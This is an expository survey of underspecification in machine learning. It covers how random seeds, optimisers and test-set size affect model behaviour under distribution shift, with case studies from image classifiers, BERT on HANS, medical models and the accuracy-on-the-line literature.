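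D'Amour and colleagues used data from British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, to build 1,000 genetic scores that predict the pressure inside the eye. The scores differed only in which genetic variant represented each cluster of variants. They performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied much more on participants from outside that group. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.20), so a score's rank in the first group accounted for about 2% of the variation in its rank in the second. A score built with a standard program for choosing variants did slightly better than the others on British participants and no better on the rest.

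### Image classifiers

Researchers cannot list a deep network's near-optimal models this way, so they have to retrain it many times. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet 30 separate times. The spread between copies is still informative, although newer models are far more accurate than either network. The researchers stress-tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains the ordinary test photographs with artificial damage, used here at its most severe level, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

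| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy across training runs is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Chance cannot explain this spread, because with 50,000 test images and an accuracy of 19.7%, chance would contribute a standard deviation of at most 0.18 percentage points.

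The copies had similar accuracy on ObjectNet but often gave different answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same categories. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 9%. The small differences in ObjectNet accuracy were larger than expected if errors were distributed randomly among the copies (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50), but the differences in ImageNet accuracy were not (p = 0.20).

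In the same table, little of the failure depends on the seed. The average copy of ResNet-50 lost 56 points when the images were pixelated, and a copy two standard deviations better than average would still have lost 51. Most of the drop therefore had a cause common to all the copies. It could be the lack of pixelated images in the training set or something in the architecture, and retraining the same pipeline cannot tell us which. BiT lost only 31 points, but it differs from ResNet-50 in both size and data. Copies of BiT also varied despite its extra training, and they varied more than copies of ResNet-50 when the contrast changed.

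### Language models and word order

Much larger differences appeared in a test of grammar. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small final layer and the order of the training examples.

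On held-out sentence pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies agreed on 93% of the pairs on average, and for 526 of the 9,815 pairs, every copy gave the wrong answer. The HANS stress test checks for reliance on shortcuts. In the training data, a sentence that reuses the words of another usually follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words and ignoring their order. HANS includes sentences for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On such swaps of subject and object, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would give 50%.

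The copies differed this much in only one of the six main categories of HANS, the one in which the two sentences have the same words in a different order and the second does not follow from the first. Accuracy across that category ranged from 5% to 55%, so the seed strongly affected how much a copy relied on the shortcut, but even the best copy was barely better than guessing. Later work suggests that the differences were systematic. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that grouping the copies by their results on this category gives essentially the same two groups as grouping them by where their weights ended up after training. The copies that made some use of grammar lie in a different low-error region from those that matched words, with worse settings in between.

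McCoy and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues also repeated the pretraining, which takes far more computation. They pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Held-out accuracy on the same task stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was 0.07. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so part of the difference arose during pretraining.

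The researchers used the same design to study stereotypes. A model that scores how similar two sentences are might rate "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". They measured this gap for many occupations and compared it with the actual share of women in each. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, although all the copies had a held-out accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. An earlier comparison of different types of model on that task had found a range from 0.31 to 0.55, so the seed mattered about as much as the type of model. More accurate copies were not noticeably more stereotyped, which suggests that the task doesn't require the stereotype.

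The held-out score predicted some stress tests better, such as accuracy on text with spelling mistakes, where the rank correlation was about 0.4. But the results of different stress tests were mostly only weakly related, so choosing the copy that does best on negation, for example, gives little assurance that it will do well on word order.

### Jordan's objection

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) shows that when researchers retrain a model and its score on an ordinary held-out test set changes, the change is mostly due to chance. The test set is a finite sample, and a model can happen to do well on those particular images without being better overall.

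Keller Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The average accuracy was 94.4% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the 10,000 test images into halves to check whether some seeds produced better models, which would do well on both halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

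Errors on individual images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% another. If the two results were unrelated, 22.0% of runs would get both right, and 21.8% did. Jordan uses this to separate luck from real differences. Let ε_i be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If errors are independent, the test error varies between runs with variance

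(1/n²) · Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i),

where n is the number of test images. Any variance beyond this comes from errors that go together, which means that some runs are really better than others. The estimate of the true variance is therefore

n/(n − 1) · [observed variance − (1/n²) · Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)].

On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would give 0.145. Subtracting the variances leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.03 points (0.033 in Jordan's more exact calculation). For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan found a true standard deviation of 0.034 points, compared with an observed 0.118.

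Jordan also explains why there is so much luck to begin with. Suppose that a share q of runs label an image "positive" in a task with two classes. Repeated runs are usually well calibrated as a group, which means that a share q of such images really are positive. A randomly chosen run is then wrong about one of them with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

while the variance of its answer between runs is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Averaging over n images gives a variance of about (error rate)/(2n) in the test score, even if all the models are equally good. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test cases, the standard deviation is 0.16 points. This formula fitted 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

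So retraining a model and keeping the copy with the best held-out score will usually achieve nothing. But networks that had trained too briefly did differ in real quality, as did copies of the larger BERT fine-tuned on a small set of 3,668 sentence pairs. The true standard deviation for the larger BERT was 2.1 points, compared with only 0.2 for the smaller BERT on the same task. In the unstable cases, some runs score poorly even on the ordinary test, so they do not belong to the near-optimal set.

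### What remains under distribution shift

Jordan's result rules out a spread in held-out scores as evidence for underspecification, but the protocol of D'Amour and colleagues requires those scores to be equal. If anything, his result confirms that the copies meet this requirement more closely than their scores suggest. Networks with equal accuracy can also give different answers. Two of his CIFAR-10 networks trained with different seeds disagreed on about 5% of images, roughly as many as each got wrong.

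He also applied his correction to ImageNet networks tested on other kinds of images:

| Test images | True standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, new photographs meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, cartoons and similar | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

On the last three sets, the true spread is five to eight times the figure for ImageNet. Jordan says that 50 runs should usually include two that differ by more than a point on the sketches. This is right if the scores follow a bell curve, since the best and worst of 50 are then about 4.5 standard deviations, or 1.2 points, apart. His figure for ObjectNet also agrees with the 0.2 points that D'Amour and colleagues found with a different network. So the variation under distribution shift is real, but it is small in absolute terms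 on these broad tests. The spreads of tens of points come from narrow tests, such as HANS, that isolate one shortcut. A broad test averages over many kinds of change, and a copy that handles one well may handle another badly.

Jordan cites a possible explanation for why the variation grows with the shift. In this theory, worked out for a simple linear classifier, the training data do less to determine behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input, so that behaviour depends more on the initial weights. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) also reports more variation between seeds under larger shifts, in small classifiers that estimate how uncertain a language model's answer is, although performance declined in a similar way for every seed.

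Jordan's figures also weaken one of the protocol's checks. If most of the spread in held-out scores is luck, those scores will correlate weakly with anything. For ImageNet, he puts the true spread at 0.034 points out of an observed 0.118, so even a perfect relation between true held-out accuracy and stress-test scores would produce a correlation of only about 0.29. With 50 models, the margin of error on a correlation is nearly that large. A weak correlation among copies of one network is therefore poor evidence that true held-out accuracy and stress-test performance are unrelated, but it does mean that engineers cannot use the held-out score to pick the copy that will do well under stress.

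Picking a copy by its stress-test score should work within the same shifted distribution, because the differences between copies are real, but it may not carry over to another. Among the pairs of image sets that Jordan compared, only the drawings and the set of paintings and cartoons had more than a negligible relation, and accuracy on one explained 14% of the variation in accuracy on the other. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined a similar question for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter the answer. Seeds that did well on one test set of handwritten digits also did well on a second, but for images of frost on Mars the correlation between results on the two sets was as low as 31%.

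### Medical models and small test sets

The medical case studies of D'Amour and colleagues are closest to real use, but some have small samples and are open to Jordan's objection. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model 10 times to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the initial weights. They tested the 10 resulting models on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between models on these photographs than on the ordinary test set.

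There were only 287 photographs from the new camera, though, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test. If errors are independent, the smaller set alone would make the spread about 3.6 times as large. The researchers compared the two spreads with a statistical test (p = 0.007). However, as they describe it, the test asks whether the spreads differ, and by Jordan's reasoning they would differ even if the copies were equally good. The probabilities the models assigned are better evidence, because two copies were calibrated almost identically on each of the four familiar cameras but differently on the new one. This result is suggestive, but it comes from just two copies and one new camera.

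Another 10 models classified skin conditions, and the researchers compared their accuracy across skin types, from light to dark. This time they accounted for group size by shuffling the skin-type labels many times and measuring how much the models' accuracy varied in random groups of the same size.

| Skin type | Test images | Chance of as much variation in a random group (p) |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
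| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only skin type IV stands out. If the four tests were independent and there were no systematic effect, there would be about an 11% chance that at least one of them gave a p-value of 0.03 or less. The researchers call the result exploratory. It is a reason to check performance by skin type across several copies of a model, but it does not establish that the seed affects that performance.

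The study of acute kidney injury had far more data, from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its model uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will develop the condition within 48 hours. The researchers trained three types of network with five random seeds each, and the 15 resulting models scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a standard measure of accuracy.

Hospital records reflect how the hospital runs as well as the patient's health. Staff take most routine blood samples in the morning and order extra tests at other times for patients who worry them. To test how much the models relied on such patterns, the researchers shifted the recorded times by a fixed amount and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between models. Of two models that differed only in the seed, one changed its risk estimates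 far more than the other, and the decisions that flipped in each were mostly for different patients or times. The time of day and the removed tests do carry some medical information, since kidney function varies during the day and the tests reflect the patient's health. But the models' unequal dependence on these signals made little difference to their scores on the unaltered data, and in a preliminary experiment a model trained without the time stamp scored just as well.

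### Claiming that one medical model beats another

Seed variance also complicates a more routine question. A researcher trains a new type of model, finds that it scores 1 point higher than an older one, and claims that the new method is better. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculate how far such claims hold up when each method has been trained only once. For models that outline organs or tumours in scans, they write the standard error of the difference as

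SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2·s_A·s_B·r)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

The first term is the ordinary uncertainty from testing on n patients, where s_A and s_B are the variation between patients and r is the correlation between the two models' results. The other two terms are new and represent the variation in each method's score between seeds. Testing on more patients reduces only the first term. If δ is 1 point for both methods, the standard error is 1.4 points even with unlimited patients. By this formula, an observed lead must exceed about 2.3 points before the chance that the other method is better falls below 5%. With a lead of 1 point, that chance is 24%. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that, with the test sets usual in the field, a lead must exceed 3 points to be convincing.

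The figure of 1 point for δ may be too high. Sanchez and colleagues took it from studies whose test sets held between 16 and 188 patients. By Jordan's formula, a two-class model with a 10% error rate would vary by about 1.8 points between seeds on 150 test cases through luck alone. Much of the 1 point may therefore be luck, which is already included in the first term. They acknowledge that their figures come from small datasets and may overstate the problem for large ones. They expect more variation within subgroups of patients.

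The calculation also applies only to claims about methods. A hospital choosing between two trained models needs to know how well those two perform on its own patients, not what another seed would have produced. Researchers comparing methods can reduce the effect of seed variation by training each one several times. Averaging over five seeds would lower the 2.3-point threshold to about 1 point.

### Seeds in larger language models

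Most language-model studies still involve a handful of seeds, because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out, fine-tuning large models is expensive. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, five times on each of 13 language tasks. In a test of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by only 0.24 points around an average of 85%, yet two copies gave different answers to 5% of the questions. In a test of word meanings, they disagreed on 21%. (One of the paper's own examples cannot be right as reported. It gives a task on which the models average 90% accuracy but any two are both correct on only 52% of cases. Two such models must both be correct on at least 80%.)

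On some tasks the accuracy itself had a standard deviation of 12 to 18 points. Variation this large probably means that some runs failed to learn the task, as in Jordan's unstable BERT runs. It is unclear whether more data would have helped. Copies tended to agree more on tasks with larger training sets, with a correlation of 0.41, but with 13 tasks that could easily be chance, and the tasks also differ in much besides size.

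Seeds can affect safety as well as accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how often language models gave harmful responses after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. In the most extreme case, five versions of a small Llama model, trained on the same data with the same settings, had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. Randomness in generating the answers may account for some of the range. Fine-tuning made the model more harmful in every case, whatever the seed.

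In a more recent example, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks comparing training sets and methods, then repeated one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured in single runs. They estimate that confirming the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each method.

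Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much the scores vary, and the 95% interval for their standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The low score also seems to reflect a partial breakdown in training, since the model from that run left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The fine-tuning therefore produced some behaviours reliably, but not the test score that the researchers had been using to choose between methods.

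Pretraining appears to be steadier, at least on average measures. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites a study that pretrained language models of several sizes with different seeds and found that training was broadly stable, with some outlier runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses from five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008. However, D'Amour and colleagues found that BERT models with similar averages can differ in their stereotypes and their handling of grammar.

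### The optimiser as a hidden choice

Engineers commonly choose an optimiser for speed or out of habit and, as with the seed, do not expect the choice to affect a model's behaviour. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) studied the optimiser's effect on forecasts of volatility, the amount by which a share's price moves in a day. They trained four network architectures with each of three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon), using 13 seeds per combination, and tested the models on 564,795 held-out observations of large US companies.

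The combinations had similar average errors, and 59 of the 66 pairwise comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. Because a lack of significance does not prove equality, the researchers also tested whether the differences lay within fixed margins. The typical error was about 0.58, and they established equivalence to within 0.005 for 31 pairs and to within 0.01 for 45.

To separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the seed, the researchers then started different optimisers from identical initial weights and gave them the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the resulting forecasts differed by 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those from repeated runs with a single optimiser. The exception was Adam against Muon in a transformer. Across the comparisons, forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the size of the error differed by less than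 0.7%. The researchers tuned the learning rate and one other setting separately for each optimiser, so they were comparing optimisers together with their usual settings.

These differences could cost money. When the researchers used the forecasts to sort shares into portfolios, two models gave almost the same return for the risk taken, before trading costs, but one model's portfolio replaced 16.3% of its holdings each day and the other's replaced 10.5%. The training objective did not account for trading, so training did not favour the cheaper model. This comparison includes years that the models had trained on, and no optimiser was cheapest for every architecture. Cortesi and colleagues do not claim that any of the strategies would make a profit.

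### Cause, and the models that retraining misses

When two copies differ only in the seed, the seed almost certainly explains why they behave differently, but it may not explain why either one fails. If some copies pass a stress test and others fail it, then the pipeline could have returned an adequate model, and the copies that failed did so because of underspecification. Few of the case studies are this clear-cut. On pixelated images and in the hardest category of HANS, some copies did worse than others but none did well, so a better seed would have reduced those failures without preventing them.

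Underspecification might still be the main cause, because the set of near-optimal models may include good ones that changing the random seed never produces. D'Amour and colleagues consider their method conservative for this reason. They suspect that varying the optimiser, batch size, data format and other conventions would reveal a much larger set, and the results on volatility forecasts support this. Repeating BERT's pretraining also revealed differences that fine-tuning from a single set of pretrained weights would have missed.

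Adding more sources of randomness does not make the trained models much more varied. Jordan took pairs of training runs with the same seed and multiplied one weight in one of the networks by 1.001 at the start. After long training, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. Accuracy also varied as much when only the initial weights differed as when the order of the data and the random alterations to the images differed too. Training seems to amplify any small disturbance until the result is a random draw from the same limited collection of models. To reach models outside that collection, researchers have to change the design of the pipeline or deliberately search for different models, as Teney and colleagues did with their training penalty.

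A small number of runs can also miss rare defects. If one run in 20 produces a model with a dangerous defect, there is a 60% chance that none of 10 runs will produce one, and a 77% chance that none of five will. Similar results from a few runs are therefore weak evidence that a pipeline is safe.

Retraining on fixed data also cannot show whether a larger sample would have helped. The spread between seeds could look the same whether the sample happens to lack the examples that would distinguish between the models or the data source never produces them. Telling these cases apart requires changing the data.

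## Evidence from comparing many models: does the test score predict performance elsewhere?

Copies of one model have nearly the same held-out score, so only a comparison of models of very different quality can show whether a much better score brings better performance under changed conditions. In the best-known such comparison, *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that for many distribution shifts, a model's held-out accuracy predicts its accuracy on the new data almost exactly. This result seems to count against underspecification.

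### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained models on one source of data, then tested each model on held-out data from that source and on data from a second source. They varied the architecture, optimiser, settings, seed and number of training examples. The study covers more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For many pairs of sources, the results lay close to a line:

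Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b.

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It converts 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, new photographs collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
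| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same categories from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

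Models on such a line still lose accuracy when the data change. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1. A model with 90% held-out accuracy should then get about 81% of the new photographs right, and a model with 95% should get about 88%. To reach 95% on the new photographs, a model would need about 98.6% held-out accuracy.

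The size of the training set did not change the line. Models trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the full set, fell on it too. More data from the same source raised both held-out and shifted accuracy, but only along this line. Training on data from another source sometimes changed the relation. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training followed a different line, with a smaller drop from held-out to shifted accuracy.

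Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why lines appear. Suppose two classes scatter around the means μ and −μ with noise σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ of length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Let the shift change the mean to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the noise to γσ. It follows that

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

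With d inputs, θ·Δ has size about 1/√d, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given θ. The last term is therefore close to zero when d is large, and all the classifiers lie near one line. This holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. If the shift acts on a shortcut that some models use more than others, the last term can be large and differ between models.

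Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no clear linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data. The starkest example is Camelyon17, in which models must detect tumours in breast tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Accuracy still varied widely when averaged over ten training runs for each type of model, so the random seed was not the only cause. Another exception was random noise added to CIFAR-10 images, where R² was only 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

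### Estimating accuracy without labels

To use the line, engineers need its slope and intercept, which normally requires labelled data from the new conditions. Baek and colleagues found a way around this for neural networks. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires no labels, and found that agreement on shifted data also rises in a line with agreement on held-out data. Where the accuracy line is clear, the two lines nearly coincide. Their method has four steps:

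1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled held-out data.
2. For every pair of models, measure how often they agree on the held-out data and on unlabelled shifted data.
3. Rescale the agreement rates with Φ⁻¹ and fit a line through them, which gives a and b.
4. Put each model's rescaled held-out accuracy into that line and convert the result back into a percentage.

For a CIFAR-10 model with 95% held-out accuracy, the agreement line predicts 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1, while the true accuracy line gives 87.9%.

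A refined version also uses the agreement of the particular models in question. Let p and p′ be a model's rescaled accuracies on held-out and shifted data, and let g and g′ be the rescaled agreement of models 1 and 2 on the same data. If all these quantities lie on one line, then

(p′₁ + p′₂)/2 = g′ + a·[(p₁ + p₂)/2 − g].

Only p′₁ and p′₂ are unknown. Each pair of models gives one such equation, so three models are enough to solve for all three shifted accuracies. The estimates were off by an average of 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.3 on satellite images. The average error was about 5 points on Camelyon17 and on the wildlife photographs, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. Baek and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether agreement follows a clear line before trusting an estimate.

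That check can miss errors. On CIFAR-10.2, another set of new photographs, the agreement line fits almost perfectly (R² = 0.996) but is steeper than the accuracy line. For a model with 95% held-out accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%. The average error on this set was 3.9 points. Nobody has fully explained why the two lines usually match for neural networks, and they don't match for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests.

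Shortcuts threaten the method because networks that share one can agree on wrong answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested a range of methods for predicting accuracy without labels and attributes their failure on some subgroup shifts to strong shortcuts. When the researchers divided images by category instead, so that the groups had no strong shortcut, the methods worked again. Newer methods use other evidence. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) compares the internal pathways behind a model's predictions on old and new data. On three sets of benchmarks, this comparison gives better estimates than agreement does. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds guidance from a second, broadly trained model, because a model's own outputs become less reliable under shift.

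### When better scores go with worse performance

If a shortcut becomes misleading when the data shift, the models that use it most should score best on held-out data and worst on shifted data. Wenzel and colleagues found no such case in an earlier comparison of many datasets and architectures. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several, reported in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, and argue that the way researchers choose models can hide such cases.

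Their main experiment used Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within nearly every pretrained network, more passes led to slightly higher held-out accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern became obvious when they added 24,000 models from a method that trains models to differ. In this larger collection, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy and then fell.

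When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, with all the pretrained networks together, the falling pattern disappeared. The plot instead showed a vertical strip of models with similar held-out scores but very different scores on shifted data, as Wenzel and colleagues had seen. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. These experiments used standard training methods, so the effect does not depend on deliberately unusual models.

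They prove that even linear regression can produce the reversal. For a numerical version, let the target be y = x1 + e, where x1 is the core feature and e is random with variance 1. Let the shortcut be x2 = y + noise, where the noise has standard deviation s. In training, s is 0.5. A model that uses only x1 has a mean squared error of 1 under all conditions. The best model for the training data predicts x1 + 0.8·(x2 − x1), and its error is

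0.04 + 0.64·s².

On the training distribution this is 0.2, compared with 1 without the shortcut. If the noise in the shortcut doubles to s = 1, the error rises to 0.68, and the shortcut still helps. It does harm once s exceeds about 1.2, and at s = 3 the error is 5.8. A model that uses the shortcut can therefore do better than one without it under a mild shift but worse under a severe one. Teney and colleagues likewise suggest that performance on the training distribution and performance elsewhere tend to rise together under mild shifts and to be inversely related under more severe ones.

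When models are plotted by test score and performance elsewhere, an inverse relation indicates structural failure, and a vertical strip, where models with similar test scores perform very differently elsewhere, indicates underspecification. Camelyon17 shows signs of both, since further training on the old hospitals tends to reduce accuracy at the new hospital, and that accuracy also varies greatly with the pretraining seed.

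### Do the benchmarks test shortcuts?

When models with higher test scores also score higher on a second data set, the reason could be that shortcuts seldom do harm, or that the shortcuts still work on the second data set. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue for the second explanation. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the correlation disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the widely used benchmarks they examined still show the correlation, which makes them poor tests of whether a training method avoids shortcuts.

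Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A model that relies on the tube will also do well at a second hospital if its images come from treated patients. But it will fail on patients who haven't yet been diagnosed, for whom the prediction matters most.

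Despite this criticism, if the second data set closely resembles the conditions in which people will use the model, a rising line is good evidence about performance in those conditions, whatever features the models rely on. But it doesn't show that the models will also perform well when a shortcut fails.

Even within a benchmark that shows the line, improvement may not extend to every kind of case. Suppose 300 of 1,000 shifted images have a misleading background:

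| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the other 700 images | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy on the 300 misleading images | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 shifted images | 57% | 68% |

Model B looks better on both tests, although it is worse on the images that expose the shortcut.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in real benchmarks. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, then used an algorithm to select shifted examples on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. They checked each selection on models not used in the search. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 over a selected 55,000. The better models'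 overall advantage must have come from the remaining 16,000 or so. In a set of drawings, by contrast, the largest group with a clear inverse relation contained only about 6% of the images.

A search like this will tend to find whatever inverse relations exist, so the selected groups do not represent what a hospital would normally see. Incorrect labels could also contribute, since a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the examples that models most often got wrong and found almost no correlation there. This makes labelling errors a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude them among less difficult examples. They also do not identify the shortcut in the X-rays. One category of lung-lining abnormality occurred in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set, a modest difference. Salaudeen and colleagues first described the overall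 line as "often" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples, but softened this to "can be" in the published version, which is the wording the evidence supports.

### How a line can hide scatter

The line and the results of repeated training are compatible because they concern different ranges of quality. Imagine four architectures, each trained with three seeds:

| Architecture | Held-out accuracy of all three copies | Shifted accuracy of the copies |
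|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 38%, 40%, 42% |
| B | 70% | 48%, 50%, 52% |
| C | 80% | 58%, 60%, 62% |
| D | 90% | 68%, 70%, 72% |

A straight line through these 12 models has an R² of 0.98. The held-out score works very well for choosing between architectures A and D, whose average shifted accuracies are 30 points apart, but it doesn't help in choosing among the three copies of D, even though the best is 4 points more accurate than the worst. If the best and worst copies of each architecture were 20 points from their average instead of 2, R² would fall to 0.32. Baek and colleagues found an R² of 0.26 on Camelyon17.

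A high R² partly reflects how different the models are. If accuracy on the shifted test has a standard deviation of 15 points across a collection, an R² of 0.99 still leaves a typical scatter of 1.5 points around the line. Miller and colleagues included models trained on 1% of the data, which widens the range. Retrained ImageNet networks usually differ by well under a point on ImageNet-V2, so they can follow the line closely and still make different predictions. The very large differences between copies of BERT appeared on a test of one shortcut, and there is little reason to expect a line for that kind of shift.

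Engineers usually choose among models with similar test scores. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares detectors of malicious prompts built on four language models. It measures AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. On data similar to the training data, all four scored between 0.996 and 0.999. On datasets left out of training, they scored between 0.829 and 0.920, and the detector that had scored lowest on the familiar data ranked second. On one of the unseen datasets, one detector caught 98.9% of the attacks and another caught none. The detectors differ in size and model family, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in performance comes from underspecification.

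### Choosing a model by its held-out score

Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the best held-out score when accuracy under the relevant shifts follows the linear trend. This works well for eliminating much weaker models but helps little with the final choice, because raising held-out accuracy from 90% to 90.2% predicts a gain of only about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10.1, and the scatter around the line may exceed that. Where higher held-out accuracy goes with lower accuracy under shift, the rule selects a worse model.

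Selecting models by their held-out scores can also distort research. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a training method for shifted data is incomplete without a rule for selecting among the models it produces. Teney and colleagues point out that if researchers select the model with the best held-out score, they discard any model that gives up some held-out accuracy for better performance elsewhere. They cite a benchmark by Lynch and colleagues, who tuned every method for held-out accuracy, obtained scores of 98% to 99%, and found no correlation between those scores and accuracy on shifted data. The experiment had little chance of finding a correlation across such a narrow range of scores.

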